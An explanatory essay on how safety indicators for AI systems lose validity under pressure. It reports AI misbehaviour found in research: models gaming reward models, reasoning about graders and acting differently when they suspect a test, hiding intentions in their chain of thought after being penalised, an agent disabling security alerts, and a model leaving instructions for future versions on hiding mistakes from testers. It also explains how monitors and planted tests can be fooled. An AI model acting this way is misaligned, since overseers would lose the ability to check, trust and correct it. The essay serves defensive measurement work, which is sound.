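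The company wrote its planted tests in January to match that month's requests, so the block rate on them is still 90 percent in June. Reviewers confirm 71 dangerous conversations in June, down from 90 in January. Dividing 71 by the supposed recall of 0.90 gives an estimate of about 79 attempts, so the company would report that a fifth of the attackers had given up. In fact, none have, and the number who get through has roughly tripled, from about 10 to 29.

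Harmless users adapt as well. A student who gets a refusal for an innocent question about viruses will rephrase it, so an increase in unusual wording isn't evidence of bad intentions. Bans change the traffic even if nobody adapts, because they remove the people whom the screen recognises most easily, and those who remain are harder to catch on average.

### What training does to a measure

A model in training adapts faster than any ambulance trust, because training makes many small changes that each raise a score.

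Developers can't have people judge every answer a model writes during training, so they collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Then they optimize the main model very strongly to score well with the reward model, which is in effect an indicator of what people want.

Gao and colleagues measured how optimising against a reward model affects the quality of answers. Human judgements cost money, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the program keeps the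 one that the smaller reward model scores highest.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the small model kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it turns into a loss.

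In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 1.02 for the best of 20 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000, and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Someone who watched only the small model's score would have continued to 60,000 and thought the answers had improved.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000 before testing it at 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing. They attribute part of the lost gain to regressional Goodhart, and the eventual fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers no longer resemble those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are better within the training data, the reward model may give high scores to absurdly long ones. They expected no adversarial effects, since their GPT-3-family models weren't capable enough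 to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model as a proxy. Performance, as judged by GPT-4, still rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a plain quadratic in d had a similar error, so the rise and fall is better established than any particular equation for it.

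Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add what had been missing, the role of the amount of data. In their account the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While K is below log M, more optimisation helps. Above that, it gains nothing and may do damage. More data buys relatively little extra gain, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the gain by only about 41 percent.

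Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best achievable score. With the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. A large model again stood in for the humans, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on the rewards, so the result may not carry over exactly to real training. They conclude that optimising a reward closely resembles using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many normally distributed options, which is roughly the situation of the engineers with their 20 screens.

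For the invented company, this is a reason not to train the assistant against its own screen. If engineers rewarded the assistant for answers that the screen doesn't flag, the number of flagged answers would fall quickly. Some of the fall would come from safer answers and some from unsafe answers that the screen misses, and the company couldn't use the screen to tell how much came from each.

### Models that recognise a test

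People behave differently when they know an inspector is watching, and some AI models now write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI built tests for scheming, the pursuit of hidden goals. As a proxy, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked that these looked like tests, and this affected how often it misbehaved.

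In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3 at different stages of its training to trace how it came to comment on being tested. During one stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at making the model more capable, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though it had not been trained on those tests. The rate on ordinary capability tests stayed at zero, so the model had not started to suspect tests everywhere.

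Schoen and Nitishinskaya prefer a broader term, metagaming, for any reasoning, beyond the task as described, about how somebody will grade or oversee the model's work. For example, a model may reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. Metagaming also rose where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

The model's incentives affected how much it reasoned about the evaluation. In one version of a test, the instructions warned the model that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above a certain level. In the other, the warning applied to scores below that level. During training, reasoning about the evaluation rose significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose.

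Training models to behave well doesn't reliably stop them from reasoning about whether they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo says that some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming in the test with the deployment threshold rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of samples between the end of capability training and the release of o3. Misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent over the same period.

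OpenAI has reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of the obvious worry that a model behaves well in tests and worse in use. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its post gives no figures for the gap. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model believes the test is about. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model may correctly notice that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it will get a good grade for following every instruction. Such a model might push past a warning in a test because it thinks the grader wants the job done, but stop at the same warning in real work.

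A test score can be too high or too low, so an operator can't correct it by subtracting a few points for the model's awareness of being tested. The scores were still useful for ranking the models.

Tests seem to predict deployed behaviour better when they contain fewer clues that they are tests. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* evaluates OpenAI's method of having a new model continue real past conversations. Models took these simulations for tests about as rarely as they did real traffic, but recognised traditional tests more often. The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less frequent in 12 of the 13 categories where the frequency changed by more than half. A set of deliberately difficult prompts was right in only 7, about the rate expected by chance, which is a large difference even though 13 cases is a small sample.

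### Reasoning that a model no longer writes down

Nearly all of this evidence depends on models writing down what they think, as do monitors that read an agent's chain of thought. If a monitor finds a bad plan there, the developer may be tempted to penalise the model for it during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this could teach the model to avoid detection, as could training against probes.

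Training that penalizes a model for the bad plans a monitor detects can lead it to make fewer bad plans or to write fewer of them down, and the score improves equally either way. Suppose a model plans to break a rule in 100 of 10,000 tasks and writes the plan down in 90 of them, and the monitor catches every written plan. If the monitor catches only 9 after training, the model may have made just 10 bad plans and written down nine in ten, or it may have made 100 as before and written down 9.

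One test pressures o3 to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and release, metagaming (reasoning about the grader) fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples in that test, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The drop in misbehaviour shows that the model isn't simply hiding plans that it still carries out in the test. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether it behaves well for good reasons or still reasons about the grader without writing it down. If it still reasons about the grader, it might misbehave wherever it believes that nobody is checking.

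Even written reasoning gets harder to measure when a model's vocabulary changes. During training, o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, and researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading. An indicator that searched for the word "test" would have missed these passages and underestimated how often o3 mentioned being graded.

Ordinary safety work can add to the pressure. Developers often turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests, then train later models until they pass. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may repeatedly favour models that are good at working out when they are being watched. Written metagaming is still rare in deployment. They confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and in about 0.03 percent of model turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic.

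### Telling adaptation from ordinary drift

Indicators also change for reasons unrelated to adaptation. New users arrive, a news story makes people curious about a virus, or an update changes how the model phrases its answers. Such drift can make an indicator as invalid as adaptation can, but the operator should respond differently. Updating the tests is enough after drift, but after adaptation, people and models will adapt to the updated tests too.

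| Who or what may have changed | Signs of adaptation | Signs of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Results bunch just inside the target; similar work without a target doesn't improve | Results shift across the whole range, with or without a target |
| Users | Change follows a new rule or refusal and is strongest among people who met it | Change also appears among people whom the screen has never refused |
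| A model in training | Behaviour depends on what the model would gain, or on whether it expects a check; the trained measure improves and others don't | Scores change with the tasks, whatever the model stands to gain |

The ambulance trusts fit the first row. Response times improved for category A calls but hardly improved for calls in the less urgent categories, which had no eight-minute target.

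A second source of data helps even more. English hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Official figures for 2004–05 put 96 percent of patients within the limit, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time. The gap suggests that the official figures were too favourable, although patients may also misremember how long they waited. Two years earlier, the survey figure had been 69 percent. Patients had no target to meet, so the eight-point increase is decent evidence that waits had become shorter. The hospitals had probably improved their service and also made their reported figures look better.

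For users, the company can compare people before and after a refusal. Suppose that over six months, the share of fraudulent requests with disguised wording rises from 20 to 60 percent among people whom the screen has refused before, and from 20 to 25 percent among everyone else. The 5-point rise common to both groups looks like drift. The other 35 points among refused users are probably adaptation, though people who persist after a refusal may have been more determined to begin with. The comparison wouldn't work for weapons requests, because the company rarely learns of the disguises that succeed.

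The two-version test of o3 applies the same logic to a model. The researchers kept the questions the same but changed what the model stood to gain, so drift in the tasks can't explain a difference between the versions.

### When a proxy survives pressure

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some indicators hold up well, depending partly on how their errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses an indicator that equals the goal plus some discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is weak, and a higher reading still means a better result on average. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal, the relationship can reverse among the top scorers, so that higher readings go with worse results.

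Suppose one in every thousand possible versions of the screen has a fault that makes it pass every planted test, perhaps because it recognises the account that sends them. If engineers compare 20 versions, there is a 2 percent chance that at least one has the fault. If an automated search compares 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent. The search will choose a faulty version if there is one, because no version without the fault gets a perfect score. The indicator is therefore useless for choosing among thousands of versions, though it is safe for choosing among a few. More searching also makes the result look better, so the score would give engineers no reason to stop.

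Another condition is that improving safety should be the easiest way to improve the reading. According to LSE's *Improving public services ambitious targets tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, targets with penalties can work when they accurately measure something important that people can't easily manipulate. Where a target is only a proxy, as in policing, gaming may undermine it. The summary counts ambulance response times as a success, which seems generous for a measure that a third of the trusts had altered, but defensible if most of the improvement was real.

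By these standards, the invented company's time from flag to action should remain a valid measure of speed, provided the software sets the time stamps and reviewers can't edit them. Tracking it would still pressure reviewers to act quickly, which could make their decisions worse. The block rate on planted tests can remain valid if the company uses it occasionally to compare versions, but it will lose validity if engineers train on the tests or earn a bonus for the result. Once it has lost enough validity, using it can do more harm than good.

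The company can distort even the outside testers' time to first success through its choice of whom to hire. This indicator looks the safest of the three because testers want to get past the screen and gain nothing by making it look effective. But if each year the company invites back the teams that took longest, perhaps because their reports were easier to present to the board, it will gradually select for weaker testers. The time to first success would then rise every year without any change to the screen.

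## Keeping indicators valid and replacing those that fail

The invented company can slow, but not stop, people and models from adapting to an indicator by controlling who sees it and what depends on the result. It can also set up ways to detect when an indicator has stopped working. Each protection means giving something up, usually money or data, and sometimes an easy way to fix a problem.

### Keeping the indicator out of training

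OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a language model monitoring other models' chains of thought could detect them exploiting loopholes. When OpenAI trained the models against this monitor by penalising them for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, and the models learned to hide their intentions.

The research paper behind that post, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training hard against what a model writes in its chain of thought. They might then release a model that behaves somewhat worse than it could, so that they can still see when it behaves badly.

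In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it tracks monitors' flags during reinforcement learning and uses them to start investigations and to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. During training and before deployment, it also measures monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Using flags only for such decisions puts much less pressure on them than using them as a reward, but it still puts some pressure on them. Suppose that of every ten training runs, eight produce a model that misbehaves openly, one produces a well-behaved model, and one produces a model that misbehaves and hides it. If the developer discards every run with many flags, half of the models it keeps will be hiding misbehavior. The developer can reduce this risk by finding out why a run produced flags before starting another.

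If the invented company wants to use a classifier in training, it can build a second one from different examples and keep the screen for measurement. The second classifier costs extra and will probably share some of the screen's blind spots.

### Keeping it out of bonuses

Bonuses put similar pressure on staff because most jobs include several tasks, and an employer can measure some of them much better than others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

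In a simple version of their model, a worker spends t₁ hours on a task the employer can measure and t₂ hours on one it can't. The employer pays a salary s plus a bonus of α for each hour's worth of measured work. The effort costs the worker C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total hours. The worker chooses the hours that maximise

s + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one adds α to the worker's pay and takes no extra effort. Any bonus above zero therefore leads the worker to drop the unmeasured task.

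Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus. Suppose a reviewer at the invented company willingly works eight hours on a fixed salary, four clearing easy cases and four thinking about hard ones. If the value of the day's work is the product of the hours spent on each, it is 4 × 4 = 16. With a bonus for each case cleared, the reviewer works ten hours instead of eight but spends them all clearing easy cases, so the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

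Real reviewers have some professional pride and wouldn't go that far. The argument also depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If careful reviewers also became faster, a bonus for speed would do less damage. But in Holmström and Milgrom's model, a fixed salary is better than a bonus when both tasks are essential and only one is measurable, even if the employer can measure that one perfectly.

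They also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The company could base part of the pay for staff who sort and assign flags on speed, and pay a fixed salary to the staff who judge the flags. It would then lose a simple way to make the second group work faster.

Managers may object that everyone ignores an indicator that carries no consequences, and evidence from ambulance services gives this objection some support. Wales had the same eight-minute target as England but did not publicly shame services that missed it, and its response times stayed poor.

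The company can answer this objection by attaching consequences to the investigation rather than the reading. When an indicator crosses its alarm level, a named person has to find the cause by a set date, and managers treat a missed investigation as a serious failure. Nobody earns more for a good reading or less for an honest bad one. If that person finds that the screen is broken, the company still has to repair it.

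This doesn't remove the incentive entirely, because investigations take time and people would rather avoid them. It helps if someone outside the screen's team does most of the investigation. The duty to investigate should also cover suspiciously good results, because a jump in the block rate to 99 percent needs explaining as much as a fall to 90 percent does.

### Tests that nobody can prepare for

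The company can give engineers some planted tests to work with and keep the rest secret, since engineers can't tune the screen on tests they have never seen. Someone outside the screen's team should write the secret tests and send them from changing accounts, so that the screen can't learn to recognise the sender.

Holding tests back leaves less data for detecting a decline. If the company keeps 200 of its 400 monthly tests secret, those 200 would detect a fall in recall from 95 to 90 percent about 79 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for all 400. The tests also become less secret with use, because every test that passes through the live system ends up in its logs, and engineers may later use those logs to train the screen.

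The company therefore has to keep writing new tests, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. It can run the old and new batches side by side for a month to avoid mistaking a difference in difficulty for a change in the screen. Tests of models also have to become more realistic as models get better at detecting them, and OpenAI says it must keep checking that the results still hold in deployment.

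A random sample has a similar advantage, since nobody can know in advance which cases a reviewer will read. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 separate tasks, and the operator reviews a random 5 percent of all tasks. The chance that the operator reviews at least one of the 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the operator instead chose the same share of tasks by a fixed rule, such as reviewing only those that touch customer data, an agent that learned the rule could reduce that chance to zero. The sample still works only if the reviewer recognises a problem when it sees one. Reviewing the sample costs the invented company about $5,000 a month and turns up very little in an ordinary month.

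### Pairing indicators that fail for different reasons

Two indicators are much more useful than one if they have different weaknesses. If each misses a failure 20 percent of the time, independently of the other, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. But if half of each indicator's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss it about 11 percent of the time. Adding a third indicator with the same blind spot lowers that only to about 10 percent.

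AI operators increasingly use AI to check AI, so they are likely to have shared blind spots. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main way of overseeing agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Outside investigators face a similar problem. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident used other agents to look for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this had its own limitations and biases.

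OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of real use and auditor agents, and argues that together they give stronger evidence than any one alone. That seems right, although the methods overlap more than they first appear to. Simulations built from real conversations share a weakness with fixed tests, because a model may recognise either as artificial.

The system's users are a more independent source. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond to an answer. A user's complaint that an agent deleted a file is evidence even if no monitor flagged the deletion. This method works badly for the harms the invented company fears most, because someone who gets real help with a weapon has no reason to complain.

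### Confirming that the monitor is switched on

An indicator that stays at zero may mean that nothing is wrong or that the sensor isn't working. The high-level alarm at Texas City never sounded, and OpenAI had monitors for misbehaving models but wasn't running them on the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began.

The company can guard against this by sending an obviously dangerous request through every route once an hour. If the screen fails to flag one, the system alerts an engineer. Any working screen would catch these requests, so they can't measure its recall, but they show whether it is connected.

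The company should also compare the number of conversations its servers handled each day with the number the screen read. If the servers handled 330,000 and the screen read 310,000, then 20,000 went unchecked, and somebody has to find out which ones. This comparison would have exposed the unconnected voice assistant on its first day.

Both checks need few resources, but they have to run on separate equipment from the screen, because a power cut that stops the screen could otherwise stop them too. Agents make this harder, since the OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts could also have disabled a check on those alerts if it had had access to the check. The check should therefore run where the agent can't reach it, and the test alert should go all the way to the person who is supposed to answer it.

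### Reading the indicators against each other

These protections will sometimes fail, so the company also needs ways to diagnose an indicator that has stopped working. HSE gives managers a simple one, which is to compare the leading indicators for a control with its lagging indicator:

| Leading indicators | Lagging indicator | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | The company is measuring in the wrong place |
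| Good | Poor | The control is ineffective, so the company is doing the wrong thing |

If staff finish every inspection on time and the plant leaks anyway, for example, the inspections aren't preventing leaks.

The first row is dangerous for an AI operator because a good lagging reading is weak evidence when harm is rare and hard to see. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the invented company's screen has failed completely, letting through all 100 dangerous requests a month instead of 5. Each one that gets through has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an outside report that month. The chance of at least one report is then about 9.5 percent with a failed screen and 0.5 percent with a working one. A month without reports therefore lowers the probability that the screen has failed only from 10 percent to about 9.2 percent. If the planted tests show poor results in the same month, the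 company should trust those results over the absence of reports.

A bad lagging reading is much more informative. In the same example, a month with at least one report raises the chance that the screen has failed from 10 to about 68 percent. The second row of HSE's table therefore still applies, but HSE assumes that the leading indicators are closely linked to the control, which may not be true if people or models have adapted to them. Good leading readings with poor lagging ones can mean that the control is ineffective, or that the leading indicators no longer measure it.

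Ratiu and colleagues propose a more systematic check using meta-indicators, which show whether the other indicators still work. They suggest eight for safety cases.

Two of these concern coverage. One counts losses that occurred when no indicator lower in the safety case had breached its threshold. The other counts breaches of higher-level claims that occurred under the same condition.

Three concern the analysis of breaches. They count cases in which:

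- an indicator breaches its threshold again before staff have finished analysing the previous breach
- staff can't find a conclusive cause
- breaches keep happening and the data offer no clue about what has changed.

The last three count failed responses, in which a repair doesn't prevent further breaches, a revised set of indicators still gives no warning, or restrictions on the system don't stop the problem.

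The first meta-indicator is the most natural one, but an AI operator will often record zero for it because it never learns of the losses. The meta-indicators for analysis and response can be measured without knowing about any harm. If the invented company opens twelve investigations in a year and finds a cause in only three, it can tell from its own records that its indicators are producing alarms nobody can use. Ratiu and colleagues describe their set as an incomplete starting point and have yet to validate it.

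### A meta-indicator that got worse

OpenAI already publishes a measure called chain-of-thought controllability, which is close to a meta-indicator for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. It measures how often a model succeeds in changing its written reasoning when instructed to. In a typical test, the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will have difficulty disguising a bad plan.

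OpenAI introduced the measure with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI called the general picture encouraging in March 2026. A few months later it was much less so. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the results for the later GPT-6 Astra, measured on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one):

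| Model | Attempts in which it changed its reasoning as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 0.3 percent, because models can control shorter reasoning more easily, but the trend within the table is steep. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when researchers told it that a monitor was reading. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only the commands it ran.

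In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or it may have misbehaved as often as Sol while the monitors caught half as large a share. The controllability results make the second explanation harder to dismiss, although a model that can disguise its reasoning on request may rarely do so unasked. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

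### A rising block rate and faster testers

The invented company has a similar puzzle. Between January and July, the block rate on its planted tests rose from 95 to 99 percent, but the average time outside testers needed for a first success fell from 26 hours to 9, well below the 20 hours the company claims.

The first of these changes is almost certainly real. A screen with 95 percent recall would miss about 20 of 400 tests a month, and its chance of missing four or fewer is less than one in 50,000. The second change is less certain because only three teams tested the screen each time. If times to success follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, a fall this large would happen by chance about one time in nine.

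The company can think of four explanations:

- The planted tests have become easier, perhaps because a new person writes them.
- The testers have become better, or have better tools.
- The screen has improved on known kinds of request but become weaker against new kinds.
- Engineers have tuned the screen on the planted tests, so it recognises those and little else has improved.

The company kept a copy of January's screen. It runs both versions on 400 current planted tests and on 400 fresh tests of known kinds, written by people who have never seen the old ones. It also assigns twelve testing teams at random, six to each version. If the planted tests have become easier, January's screen will also block 99 percent of the current ones. If the testers have improved, they will get past both versions quickly. If the screen has improved on known kinds of request, the current version will do better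 than January's on the fresh tests too.

The (invented) results are:

| Version of the screen | Current planted tests blocked | Fresh tests blocked | Testers' average time to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 95% | 93% | 24 hours |
| July | 99% | 92% | 8 hours |

January's screen still scores 95 percent on the planted tests, so they haven't become easier. The testers took three times as long to beat it as the July version. Chance would produce that difference only about 3 percent of the time, so better testers probably don't explain it either. The July version's advantage disappears on the fresh tests, where the one-point difference is well within chance, so the engineers have tuned the screen on the planted tests, intentionally or not.

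The company's claim that the screen catches at least 90 percent of known kinds of request may still be true, but its claim about new kinds is almost certainly false. The tuning may have made the screen narrower, but the company has to read the testers' successful requests to find out. In the meantime it should consider going back to January's version.

### A written rule for retiring an indicator

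The company should decide how to retire an indicator before it needs to, because every manager will have a reason to defend a figure of 99 percent. Its rule might be:

- Every quarter, and after every major update, the person responsible for the indicators runs 400 fresh tests alongside the 400 in use.
- If the block rate on the tests in use is at least 4 points higher, the company suspends the indicator and stops citing it as evidence for any claim.
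- The company repeats the check with another fresh set. If the gap is still there, it retires the old tests.
- The replacement runs alongside the old indicator for three months where possible, so that the two records overlap.
- A bad reading is never a reason for retiring an indicator.

If both sets of tests were equally hard and the screen's recall was 95 percent, chance would produce a gap of 4 points only about once in 200 checks. The gap in July was 7 points. Without the last item in the rule, a company could drop the indicators that embarrass it. Engineers can still use the retired tests to check that an update hasn't broken anything obvious.

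HSE advises companies to review the whole set of indicators every few years, and whenever they introduce a risky new process, change the plant's design, or lose experienced staff. It warns that the indicators may otherwise become meaningless. Every few years is too slow for an AI system that changes every month. UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, suits AI better. As Ratiu and colleagues explain, it requires developers to consider whether the indicators need updating whenever they assess a software update's effect on safety. It also highly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what later happened, and recalibrating the indicators.

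### Evaluators inside the company

A company that writes its own rule can also make exceptions to it, which is the main argument for outside checks. Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a developer and test its safety claims. Apollo Research bases its approach on specific claims, and monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six for monitoring, starting with the claim that monitors run everywhere the company uses its agents. An evaluator working inside the invented company could have found out how its engineers reached 99 percent.

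Under the terms of its pilot at OpenAI, which Zvi quotes, Apollo will publish two reports that include its methods, its limitations and the questions it couldn't assess. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. According to UA.News, OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Zvi welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

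Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Holmström and Milgrom's argument applies here too, because a firm that wants to keep a large client has a reason to put less effort into finding problems that nobody else would notice.

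Independence doesn't solve the technical problems either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure that anyone can learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test setting.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), would make outside checks more uniform. Third parties would verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to confidential information. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. Stating the level would help readers interpret the result, since auditors doing a short audit of the invented company could easily accept its 99 percent figure without asking how the engineers reached it. The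 higher levels would cost more and require companies to reveal more.

### What the law requires

The EU and California both require some reporting of serious incidents. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report them. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to monitor their models after release and to give independent evaluators access for that purpose. The deadline for a first incident report is 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

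California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

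Most of the incidents that SB 53 lists involve actual harm, but one kind can be a near miss. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In both texts, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident. A company that monitors less will have fewer incidents to report, so a regulator, like the company itself, can't tell from a low count alone whether incidents are rare or going undetected. Neither text sets a minimum level of performance for safeguards, such as a minimum recall. An outside check of how well a company can detect incidents would therefore make its reports much easier to interpret.

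### How much to publish

Outsiders can check only the evidence that developers disclose. OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for reporting misalignment in September 2026, writing that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves", according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. OpenAI also published six reports of concerning behaviour at the time. One described how GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, repeatedly left instructions for future versions on how to conceal mistakes from testers. Other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models only because OpenAI disclosed it.

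Publishing a planted test destroys most of its value. Attackers can study it, engineers can tune safety measures to it, and it may end up in later models' training data. Publishing the results can also help attackers, because a table of block rates by product route shows which route is weakest.

The invented company can publish most of what outsiders need without revealing its live tests. It can report how many tests it sent, who wrote them, how it chose them, and whether each claim met its threshold. An evaluator bound by confidentiality can see the tests and the results for each route. The company can also publish a cryptographic hash of each month's tests before it uses them. The hash is a short code computed from the test file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. When the company later releases the tests, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it didn't swap difficult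 tests for easier ones.

A developer can release its retired tests so that other researchers can judge whether they were realistic. It should first run them all through the current screen again, because any that still get through would show attackers what to try.
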